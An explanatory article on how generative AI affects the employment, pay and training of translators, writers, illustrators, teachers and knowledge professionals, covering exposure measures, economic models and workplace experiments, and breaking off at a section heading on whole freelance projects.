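# Generative AI and the livelihoods of creative workers, teachers and knowledge professionals

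## The occupations, the technology and the dispute

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, after training on large collections of existing work. Its spread has raised questions about the employment, income and working conditions of writers, illustrators, translators, teachers, lawyers, programmers and others who earn their living from work it can now produce in whole or in part. Most of these occupations have faced these questions since 2022, though translators faced an earlier version in 2016.

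Creative work is paid work that produces original expression: writing, illustration, photography, music, performance, design and literary translation. Knowledge professionals mainly read, analyse, write and advise, in fields such as law, consulting, journalism, software and accounting. Translation can belong to either group, since translating a novel is creative work but translating a pump manual is closer to technical writing. Teachers fit neither description well, because they prepare and mark a good deal of written material but also spend much of the day in a classroom with children.

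### How each occupation earns its money

Clients usually commission illustrators, designers and photographers for an agreed fee, sometimes with a further licence fee for each new use. Book authors earn royalties, a percentage of what each copy brings in, often with an advance that the royalties must first repay. Songwriters and recording musicians also earn royalties when somebody streams or broadcasts their work. In film and television, writers and performers receive a fee for the original job and then residuals, which are further payments when a studio reuses the work. Royalties and residuals pay creators for work done years earlier, so a drop in new commissions can take a while to reduce their income.

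Some creators also hold salaried jobs, and official wage figures mostly cover those jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* gives a median annual wage of $73,690 for May 2023, but that figure excludes the many writers who are self-employed.

Most translators charge by the word. In a 2024 survey cited in Slator's *How Much Does Translation Cost*, 77 per cent of linguists charged by the word of the source text and 13 per cent by the word of the translation. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, collected rates from 370 freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgian translation agencies paid an average of €0.10 per source word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing (correcting machine translations). On most translation jobs, the agencies also applied discounts linked to computer-assisted translation software, which reuses passages from earlier translations.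 Swiss freelancers more often charged their direct clients by the line.

When a bad machine draft needs extra correction, translators are paid for the additional time if they charge by the hour, but not if they charge by the word. Of the 81 Belgian freelancers who answered a question about this, 59 preferred an hourly rate for post-editing. But agencies paid by the source word in 63 of the 79 cases that the Belgian respondents described.

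Governments pay most schoolteachers, usually on a scale that rises with qualifications and years of service. The number of posts depends on enrolment, class-size rules and how much a government is willing to fund. A tool that halves lesson-planning time doesn't change a teacher's monthly salary, so any early effect should be on how much the teacher works in the evenings and at weekends. Private tutors charge by the hour, so their position is closer to a freelancer's.

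Lawyers, consultants and accountants typically earn a salary or a share of profits from a firm, which bills its clients by the hour or charges a fixed fee. If software halves the time that a contract review takes, a firm that bills by the hour loses half its fee and must raise its rate or find more work to make up the difference, while a firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving. Journalists and programmers are mostly salaried, though a minority freelance and are paid by the article or project.

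### Why these occupations met generative AI early

Unlike a haircut, a translation, logo or legal memo can be delivered as a file, without the client ever meeting the person who made it. An AI model's version can be delivered the same way.

Developers also trained their models on files like these, including books, articles, photographs and code, much of it gathered from the internet. Translation systems learned from existing human translations. Trades that had published much of their work had therefore also published many examples for models to learn from. 樊 (2026) reports in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' rice bowl?") that Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, spoke at a book fair there in June 2026 and listed the unsettled limits on this use of copyrighted translations among the profession's open problems.

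Much of this work is also bought one job at a time. A company that wants fewer staff translators has to dismiss somebody, with whatever notice and severance the law requires, but it can cut freelance translation by sending out less work. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) makes this point about the vulnerability of independent translators, who were just over half of its respondents. AFP's *'My job is going'* describes a translator in Brighton, England, named Spengler who, without being laid off by an employer, no longer gets requests for press releases or user manuals, the jobs on which newcomers to the trade usually start.

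Little of this applies to schools. Worksheets are digital and plentiful, but classroom teaching is not, and schools rarely pay for teaching by the piece. The knowledge professions fall somewhere in between, because their output is digital but most of their staff are salaried.

### From neural translation to agents

Google Translate launched in 2006. Systems of that period assembled sentences from statistical tables of phrases, and the results often conveyed little more than the gist. Neural machine translation tools emerged in 2016, and Bowker and Rodrigues date a decade of upheaval in the translation profession from that year. A neural network takes in the whole source sentence and generates the translation word by word, which produced far more fluent drafts. Correcting such a draft, known as post-editing, could in theory be quicker than translating from scratch, and the practice spread.

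Image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, reached the public in 2022: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April, Midjourney in July and Stable Diffusion in August. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, producing essays, lesson plans, advertising copy and computer code from written instructions. Researchers commonly use its launch to divide "before" from "after", although by then illustrators had been exposed to image generators for some months and translators to neural translation systems for six years.

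The next large change was the move from chatbots to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out jobs with many steps and return the finished product. One benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, gives agents real freelance projects and measures the share of results that are acceptable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best agents managed 2.5 per cent when the index was published in 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* ("The big ranking of AI workers", 2026).

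An employer's standard is harder to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even so, agents already do a great deal at the companies that build them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company had six hours of interactive agent work for every hour of employees' work. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but others may come to use agents in a similar way.

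Translation was by then the most automated of these occupations. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* ("AI translates a trillion words a month") that Google Translate was handling about a trillion words a month. According to figures Peng gave in Beijing, companies in China delivered nearly 30 per cent of translation jobs using technology alone and about 40 per cent using machine translation with post-editing.

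### Exposure, use and comparison

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up. The usual definition comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They took the official list of tasks for each US occupation and asked whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, would at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that meet this test. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, by Makridis, gives scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers and about 0.04 for dancers.

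Exposure scores are safer for ranking occupations than for counting affected jobs. The composer's 0.70 means that software could speed up most of what composers do, not that seven in ten, or any, will lose their work. The score also depends on which technology is assessed and what does the rating. The original ratings describe the models of early 2023, whereas *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the test of halving the time but applies it to the agentic chatbots of 2026. Lund and colleagues also cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models do the rating and found that average exposure diverged 3.6-fold.

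Automating use of the software does a task in a person's place, as when a manufacturer uses a translation system for its user manual instead of hiring a translator. Complementary use helps a person with a task that remains theirs, as when an illustrator asks a model for twenty rough ideas and then draws the picture herself. The same program can be used both ways, and an exposure score does not distinguish between them.

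Post-editing shows how awkward the division can be. Translators still have a job, but the machine now does the part that used to define it, working out how to carry a meaning into another language, and they check the result. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* contrasts this with software, where experienced developers have handed over the typing of code but still design the system.

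To measure what AI has done to an occupation, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If illustrators' earnings fell by 8 per cent after 2022 while those of a similar but little-exposed group fell by 3 per cent, researchers using this method would attribute the remaining 5 percentage points to AI. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to places rather than occupations, and finds that after the Google Translate mobile app launched, translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where uptake was higher.

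The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they would have. If exposed occupations were already losing ground before November 2022, a careless comparison will attribute the whole decline to ChatGPT.

### Employment, income and working conditions

Employment, income and working conditions can change separately, and often do in freelance work, so asking only whether AI is "taking jobs" leaves out part of its effect on livelihoods.

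A translator who produces 400 words an hour from scratch at the average Belgian agency rate of €0.10 a word earns €40 an hour. If her agencies switch her to post-editing at €0.06 a word, she must correct about 667 words an hour to earn the same. If careful checking limits her to 500, she earns €30. Her hourly income has then fallen by a quarter, but a count of employed translators would not reflect this because she has kept every client and works the same hours.

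Some working translators report worse numbers than those in that example. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same amount. Others the newspaper interviewed said that thorough post-editing is duller than translation, and harder because they must check the draft against the source line by line. These few accounts don't show how common such cuts are, but they do show that pay and conditions can worsen together while the job survives.

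People can also be more satisfied with their work than with their income. Among the Belgian freelancers whom Girletti and Lefer surveyed, 38 per cent were satisfied with their income and 64 per cent with their working life as a whole. Many said they liked the work and the freedom of freelancing.

In salaried occupations, by contrast, employment can fall while each worker's pay stays the same. If a law firm stops hiring trainees and keeps everyone else on the same salary, employment falls and average pay rises, because the lowest earners have dropped out of the average. Teachers' hours might shrink or grow while the number of posts and the pay in a school system stay the same. Wage statistics that cover only employees also miss freelancers, whose rates can change from one job to the next.

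### The dispute

People also disagree about how much priority these effects should have relative to catastrophic risk. Near-term economic harm means lost work, lost income or worse working conditions, either now or expected within a few years. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some critics hold that governments, funders and the press neglect the economic harm in favour of a catastrophe that remains speculative. The distraction argument is their claim that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or resources from present harm. Others think that both matter and need not compete, while a third group thinks catastrophe matters more because it would do far more harm and allow no recovery.

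## How cheaper output can lower or raise pay and employment

Software that lets a translator work twice as fast could halve the number of translators, or it could make translation so cheap that clients order far more of it and the trade grows. Economic theory allows both outcomes, and which to expect depends on who buys the work, how much more they would buy at a lower price, and whether they still need a person to produce it.

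### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study the question start from a model that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo developed with co-authors. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, each of which goes to the worker or machine that can do it more cheaply. An illustrator's tasks might include talking to the client, making rough sketches, drawing the final picture and revising it. An image generator might take over the rough sketches, speed up the colouring and leave the conversation with the client unchanged. It may also create new tasks, such as checking that a generated picture doesn't resemble a copyrighted character.

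Automation displaces people from the tasks it takes over, but it also lowers the cost of the finished product, which can bring in more orders and so more work on the remaining tasks. New tasks add work directly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. They find that this effect always raises the demand for labour. They attribute slow employment growth over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

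Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, divide new technologies into five kinds, according to whether they make workers better at what they already do, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. They consider only the last kind unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new human expertise instead of making existing expertise cheap. Post-editing is hard to classify because it was a new task for translators but draws on expertise they already had.

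### The simplest case

The price elasticity of demand, written here as e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that software multiplies output per hour by a factor a, and that competition pushes the price down in proportion, to 1/a of its old level. Buyers then want a^e times as much. Since each hour now yields a times as much, the hours of labour they need change by a factor of

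a^e ÷ a = a^(e−1).

If output per hour doubles and e is 0.5, hours fall by about 29 per cent. If e is 1, hours do not change, and if e is 1.5, they rise by about 41 per cent. Hourly pay stays the same in all three cases because the worker sells twice as many units per hour at half the price.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces, which is much less than a doubling. With a 30 per cent gain, hours would fall by 12 per cent if e is 0.5 and rise by 14 per cent if e is 1.5.

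Elasticity can also change as an industry ages. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and jobs*, examined two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. In each industry, employment at first grew alongside automation because demand was highly elastic. Later, buyers had most of what they wanted, so further price cuts increased sales only slightly and continuing automation reduced employment. In cotton textiles and primary steel, job growth lasted a century or more. Optimists about AI can fairly cite this history, but automated mills still needed some human labour for every yard of cloth, while AI can produce a page of text without any.

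### Where the simple case breaks

The formula assumes that labour is the only cost. A client who pays a translation agency also pays for project management, software and the agency's margin. If labour makes up half the price and output per hour doubles, the price falls by only a quarter, so demand has to be far more elastic for total hours of work to grow.

| Price elasticity | Change in hours if labour is the whole price | Change in hours if labour is half the price |
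|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −33% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% |
| 2.5 | +183% | +3% |

If labour makes up half the price, the break-even elasticity is about 2.4. Translated novels are a more complicated case because the translator's fee is a small part of what a reader pays. A lower fee hardly changes the retail price, but it might lead a publisher to translate a book it would otherwise have turned down.

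The formula also assumes that a person works on every unit sold. In the favourable case above, where hours rise by 41 per cent, human hours would fall below their starting level if software working alone supplied more than about 29 per cent of the output. Technology alone already delivers about that share of translation jobs in China, according to Peng Tianyang's figures. Demand for translation may well be very elastic, judging by Google Translate's traffic, but serving that traffic creates hardly any work for translators.

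Some writing also now takes little human work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts and articles made in different products. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for office tasks, the median conversation took 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, which lets the model work through many steps on its own, the median session contained a single human prompt. Somebody still had to ask for the article but spent almost no time writing it. Workers fare worst when software does their work at only slightly lower cost, because they lose the work and the small price cut attracts few new buyers.

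The formula also holds buyers' incomes fixed. That is reasonable for one small trade, because translators, for example, buy very little of the world's translation. It is less reasonable if many occupations lose income together. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper, models this case. In its model, each firm gains from automating, but the resulting loss of workers' spending is spread across all firms, so they automate more than is best for firms and workers together. More productive AI increases this excess automation, because each firm expects to win customers from its rivals, but all of them expand equally and none does. The model does not imply that people end up worse off on balance, since lower prices let each dollar buy more.

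The formula has little application to schoolteachers, since no price falls when a teacher plans lessons faster.

### Who keeps the saving

In the simplest case, the price per unit falls just enough to offset the rise in output per hour, so hourly income stays the same. Freelancers' rates often fall further than that, as the earlier Belgian example showed. Suppose an agency moves a translator from writing 300 words an hour at 10 cents each to post-editing 500 words an hour at 5 cents. Her output rises by two thirds but her rate halves, so her hourly income falls from $30 to $25. She would need 6 cents a word to get back to $30.

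The total amount of work depends on what the agency does with its saving. If it halves its price to clients and e is 1.5, they order 2.8 times as many words and translators' total hours rise by about 70 per cent, though at lower hourly pay. If e is 0.5, the same price cut reduces total hours by 15 per cent and translators' combined income by 29 per cent. If the agency leaves its price unchanged, orders don't grow, hours fall by 40 per cent and combined income halves.

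An agency may push the rate below 6 cents because it overestimates how much time a machine draft saves. It may also be able to do so because its translators have few other clients, especially if every agency is making the same change. And if correcting a draft takes less skill than writing one, people who could not have competed for the original work can compete for this, which can leave more people employed in the trade at lower pay.

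### Crowded markets for attention

Novels, songs and stock photographs compete for attention, so cheaper production may hurt their makers even if prices stay the same. Suppose readers spend $1 million a year on one kind of novel, and writing one takes $2,000 worth of an author's time. If anyone can publish and every book has an equal chance, authors will keep entering until there are 500 novels, each earning $2,000 on average. If software then halves the cost of writing a novel and readers spend no more than before, authors will keep entering until there are 1,000 novels earning $1,000 each.

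If income per book halves, an author who uses the software to write twice as many books earns what she did before, while one who writes the same number as before earns half as much, even though no publisher has replaced her with a machine. In practice, newcomers would probably lose most, because established authors have readers who look for them by name. Some of the extra books might also bring in new readers and new money. Data from book and image platforms give some measure of how crowded these markets have become.

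### What beginners know

Workers are interchangeable in both of those examples, but the effects may differ greatly between a trainee and someone with twenty years' practice. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, distinguishes codifiable knowledge, the rules and procedures that people can pass on in manuals and databases, from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words. For example, a law graduate and a partner both know what the textbook contains, but the partner also knows which clause a particular client will refuse to sign.

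Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI more readily replaces codified knowledge, the core of formal education, and complements the tacit knowledge of senior staff. Beginners would then be most at risk, because codified knowledge is most of what they can offer employers. The economists give this as one possible reason for the weak hiring of young workers they found in American payroll records.

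In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years' experience similarly put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned tasks that need judgement and an understanding of context. However, these are people's opinions of their own work, and experienced workers may overrate their judgement. The sample also leans heavily towards computing.

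Machines can learn some tacit knowledge. Neural translation systems learned from human translations, which reflect judgements that the translators themselves might have struggled to explain. Experience may protect workers best in tasks that leave no written record, such as calming an angry client or a noisy class.

### The training that junior work paid for

If software does the beginners' work, a profession may also lose its means of training experts. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have reason not to pay for general training, because rivals can hire away the people they train. Junior work avoided this problem by letting trainees bring in money while they learned. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm, which can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If software reviews the contracts, the firm loses the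 revenue that paid for the associate's training.

Garicano and Rayo model this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. A trainee has no money to pay for lessons and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so in exchange for training she does menial work for less than it is worth. AI makes that work nearly worthless, because a trainee now has to know more than the software to be useful. But it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which raises the return on training.

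The outcome depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which *Training in the Age of AI* defines as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The paper proves that if the ratio exceeds Euler's number, about 2.718, the career stays at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that number, the senior worker has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the career collapse.

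Suppose a trained lawyer using AI produces work worth $400 an hour, while a novice who is barely better than the software produces $100. The ratio is 4, and the firm should continue training people. If better software raises the novice's output to $200 but leaves the lawyer's unchanged, the ratio falls to 2 and the model no longer guarantees that training will continue. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so a ratio of 2.6 would not by itself give a firm reason to end its training scheme.

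*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) describes two remedies that could preserve the apprenticeship bargain. Trainees could accept lower pay for some years after they qualify, or governments could subsidise apprenticeships with grants or loans. Both would be expensive, the first for trainees and the second for governments. Rayo would prefer universities to teach students enough that they are worth more than the software from their first day at work.

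Ide raises a related worry, though in his model the number of junior jobs need not fall. Novices learn by working beside an expert, and each eventually becomes as good as her mentor. The best experts have more applicants than places. Suppose a leading law firm needs ten trainees, and software then does half of their work. The firm hires five. The other five find jobs at a weaker firm, which can now afford to hire them, so output rises and nobody is unemployed. But half the group now learns from worse lawyers and later passes on worse habits to their own trainees.

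Ide's model includes an opposing effect. If automation also cuts the time an expert spends supervising each piece of work, the best experts can take on more work and may end up training more people than before. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. In some anecdotal reports, graduates are joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

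Both models assume that an expert and a novice work side by side. Freelance translators often learned alone, by translating press releases and user manuals, and their clients unintentionally paid for the practice. When machines take over those jobs, no firm sees a gap in its own future staffing, so nobody has an obvious reason to replace the practice the jobs provided.

### How researchers score exposure

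Researchers rank occupations by exposure to find out where these effects might occur. *GPTs are GPTs* scores a task 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's beta is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting double. For example, if a job has ten equally weighted tasks, and a model could halve the time for three on its own and four with added software, its beta is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

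The share of occupations counted as exposed depends heavily on the 0.5 weight given to tasks that need added software. Based on human raters' scores, 21.6 per cent of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed at that weight, but the figure falls to 2.3 per cent if those tasks count for nothing and rises to 47.3 per cent if they count in full. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which re-rated 18,796 pairs of occupation and task with seven newer models, describes the weight as a choice that no data can settle. After adjustment to match observed use, its index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do at a weight of 0.5, but more when only direct exposure counts. The 2023 ratings are also uncertain, since human raters and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of tasks under the beta scoring.

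Other indices are based on how people actually use AI. In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published one called observed exposure. It counts a task if the task is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and enough people use Claude for it at work. The measure gives full weight to use that automates a task and half weight to complementary use, and an occupation's score reflects the time spent on each task. The two kinds of index differ widely. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 per cent.

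Observed use also leaves out some work done with AI, such as that of lawyers who use a specialist legal service instead of Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory used the 2023 ratings as a filter, so a task those ratings marked as unexposed scores zero however often people bring it to Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an alternative that drops the filter and draws on the use of both Claude and ChatGPT.

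*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that splitting beta into its two parts does not show whether AI replaces people or helps them, because the parts differ only in their technical requirements. Usage data are more informative but do not settle the question either. Anthropic's index classes a request such as "translate this document" as automation, whether the user is a translator who wants a first draft, a company that used to hire translators, or a tourist reading a menu. In the June figures, 42 per cent of translation conversations were for work and 44 per cent were personal.

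A high exposure score is good reason to expect that the work will change, because it means that software could save time on much of it. Suppose software doubles the speed of tasks that fill 70 per cent of working hours in two occupations. A job that took ten hours now takes six and a half, so output per hour rises by a factor of about 1.54. In the simplest case, hours of labour fall by 19 per cent in the occupation where e is 0.5 and rise by 24 per cent in the one where e is 1.5. Both occupations have the same exposure score, so the score cannot be used to predict which of them will lose hours.

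Which tasks remain also matters. Anthropic cites work by Gans and Goldfarb on jobs whose tasks depend closely on one another. Employment in these jobs may not change until AI affects every task. In a job with a score of 0.9, employment could then stay the same for years and change suddenly once software can do the last tenth of the work.

Employers also change the jobs that the scores describe. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to generative AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52 per cent of the decline came from employers' shift towards less exposed kinds of job, and another 39.5 per cent came from changes to the tasks listed for the same kinds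 of job. A fixed score for each occupation would miss those changes in tasks. Advertisements show only what employers ask for, and the work itself may change more slowly or more quickly than its description.

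## Experiments that compare work done with AI, without it and by it alone

Researchers measure the time savings that exposure scores only estimate by giving similar people the same work, some with AI and some without. If they assign AI at random, any large difference in speed or quality between the two groups should come from AI. A newer kind of test compares what AI produces alone with what a paid professional produced.

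### The early trials

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported one of the first trials in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and data analysts, to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails like those in their own jobs. Each piece was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Half the participants could use ChatGPT for their second piece. On average, they finished it 40 per cent faster than the other half, and experienced professionals from the same occupations rated their work 18 per cent higher. People who had done badly on the first piece improved most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. But many users submitted ChatGPT's draft with little editing, so the trial partly measured how well the software wrote alone.

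In *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in their experiment. About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and scored about 40 per cent higher for quality than those without it. The rest had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet would mislead anyone who missed details in the staff interviews. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Graders still thought their recommendations were better written, whether or not they were correct, which would make the mistakes harder for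 a manager to catch.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. About a third wrote unaided, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea and a third could ask for up to five. Six hundred readers rated the stories from the five-idea group about 8 per cent higher than the unaided ones for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, a score that included how publishable the story seemed. But the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did. Each writer had good reason to take the help, although a publisher who received only assisted stories would have had less variety to choose from. The writers were not professional authors, and an established novelist might gain less from somebody else's ideas.

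*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study of the period, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during live chats. The company decided who got the tool and when, so the study used difference-in-differences to compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. Those with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. The newest and least skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Random assignment would have made the comparison more reliable, but the study covers thousands of people doing their actual jobs.

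In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) review later research and find that whether AI helps beginners most depends on the tool. Some studies found the largest gains among experienced workers.

Their own trial is evidence that the way people use AI also matters. They recruited 297 knowledge workers online to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, half used an interface that had them state their goals and divide up the task before the model wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs, and still did better on the second, which they wrote without the extra controls. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding than the others did. Workers' impressions may therefore be a poor measure of whether AI is improving what they produce.

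### Six months of ordinary work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on people doing their normal jobs, whereas in a laboratory trial the researcher sets the task and usually picks one that suits the software. The experiment ran at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, and each firm kept the random assignment for six months. Half of the 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. Most of the research team worked for Microsoft. The team had records of actions in these programs, such as opening an email or joining a meeting, but could not see the contents, so it could measure time but not quality.

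Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, against an average of 11.7 hours beforehand. Many seldom used it, though. Average use ranged from 6 per cent of weeks in one firm to 75 per cent in another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than their previous work habits did. Among people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. They also gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour, and spent about 50 minutes less on email outside working hours.

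Little else changed. Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before and spent as long in meetings, although people used Copilot most in meetings. They completed no more documents as main author. Documents that several people worked on were ready about 25 per cent sooner, in nine days instead of twelve. Across all documents, the estimated saving was only about 5 per cent, and the data were too noisy to rule out no saving. A companion report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), puts this saving at 12 per cent. Both estimates are far below the 40 per cent that Noy and Zhang found for single pieces of writing.

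Output can also rise in real workplaces. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* cites research in which software developers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, completed 26 per cent more tasks. Programmers often have more tasks waiting, whereas few people who finish their email early look for more to answer.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for the lack of change in meetings and documents. The software may have made this work quicker but also led people to do more of it, so that the two effects cancelled out. Alternatively, changing this work may require colleagues to agree. A worker can tidy an inbox alone but can't shorten a team meeting or take over a colleague's reports alone. They favour the second explanation because they saw no shift in the kinds of meetings people attended that would point to the first.

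People whose close colleagues also had Copilot did not change their work detectably more than others, as they should have if coordination was the obstacle. But even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, only 37 per cent of close co-workers had access on average, which may have been too few for a team to reorganise around the tool. The assistants of 2023 and 2024 also mostly summarised and drafted. A firm whose whole staff can hand work to agents, as Anthropic's could by August 2026, may reorganise much more.

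### Why faster tasks need not change jobs or pay

A saving of 3.6 hours is 9 per cent of a 40-hour week. Eleven regular users would save about 40 hours a week, the equivalent of a full-time job, but in small pieces spread over eleven people's days. To cut a post, their employer would have to notice the saving, divide one person's duties among the other ten and get them to accept the extra work.

The employer might not notice the time saved from the usual counts of output, because regular users in the Copilot experiment answered no more emails and completed no more documents. Salaried staff, like teachers, earn no more for finishing a task sooner. Some of the benefit went to the workers, who worked less in the evenings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that time savings like these explain why people are keen to use such tools even without large effects on earnings.

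Customer support is different because the employer counts the output. If agents resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, the company can handle the same number in 13 per cent fewer hours. It can see the gain in its records and hire fewer agents, unless customers bring more issues. Freelancers' clients can simply offer less for the next job.

A faster step also may not speed up the whole job. If a consultant drafts a report in one day instead of three but the client still takes two weeks to comment, the project ends only two days sooner. Checking the AI's work can take up some of the time saved, as the case with the misleading spreadsheet suggests. To catch GPT-4's mistake, a consultant would have had to read the interviews closely, which was most of the work.

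### Trained writers against models tuned on authors' books

Software that can do a job alone threatens workers more directly, because a client may not need anyone to operate it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, tested whether AI could do this for literary prose. Writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style. Twenty-eight of the readers were trained writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

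At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. For 30 of the 50 authors, the researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means readers favoured AI and one below 1 means they favoured the human writer.

| Readers | Style, instructions only | Quality, instructions only | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, fine-tuned |
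|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is. The trained readers' 1.87 means they judged the fine-tuned model's excerpt better written about 58 per cent of the time, and the general readers' 5.42 corresponds to 70 per cent. Still, the trained readers had strongly preferred human prose when the models were given only instructions, and fine-tuning reversed that. Fine-tuning seems to have removed clichés and other habits typical of AI writing. A detection program flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts written from instructions as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models.

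General readers preferred AI writing for quality even before fine-tuning. This matters for writers' incomes because most book buyers have no training in fiction. But two general readers shown the same pair of texts agreed only slightly more often than chance.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 per cent of what the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a coherent novel, and a 450-word excerpt is too short to test plot or structure. The human writers also had to imitate another author, which is rarely what readers want from a novelist. The result therefore applies most directly to ghostwriting, series fiction and other commissions where the client wants a particular voice. For that work, a writer's existing books may be enough to train a cheap model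 that can compete with the writer.

### Whole freelance projects

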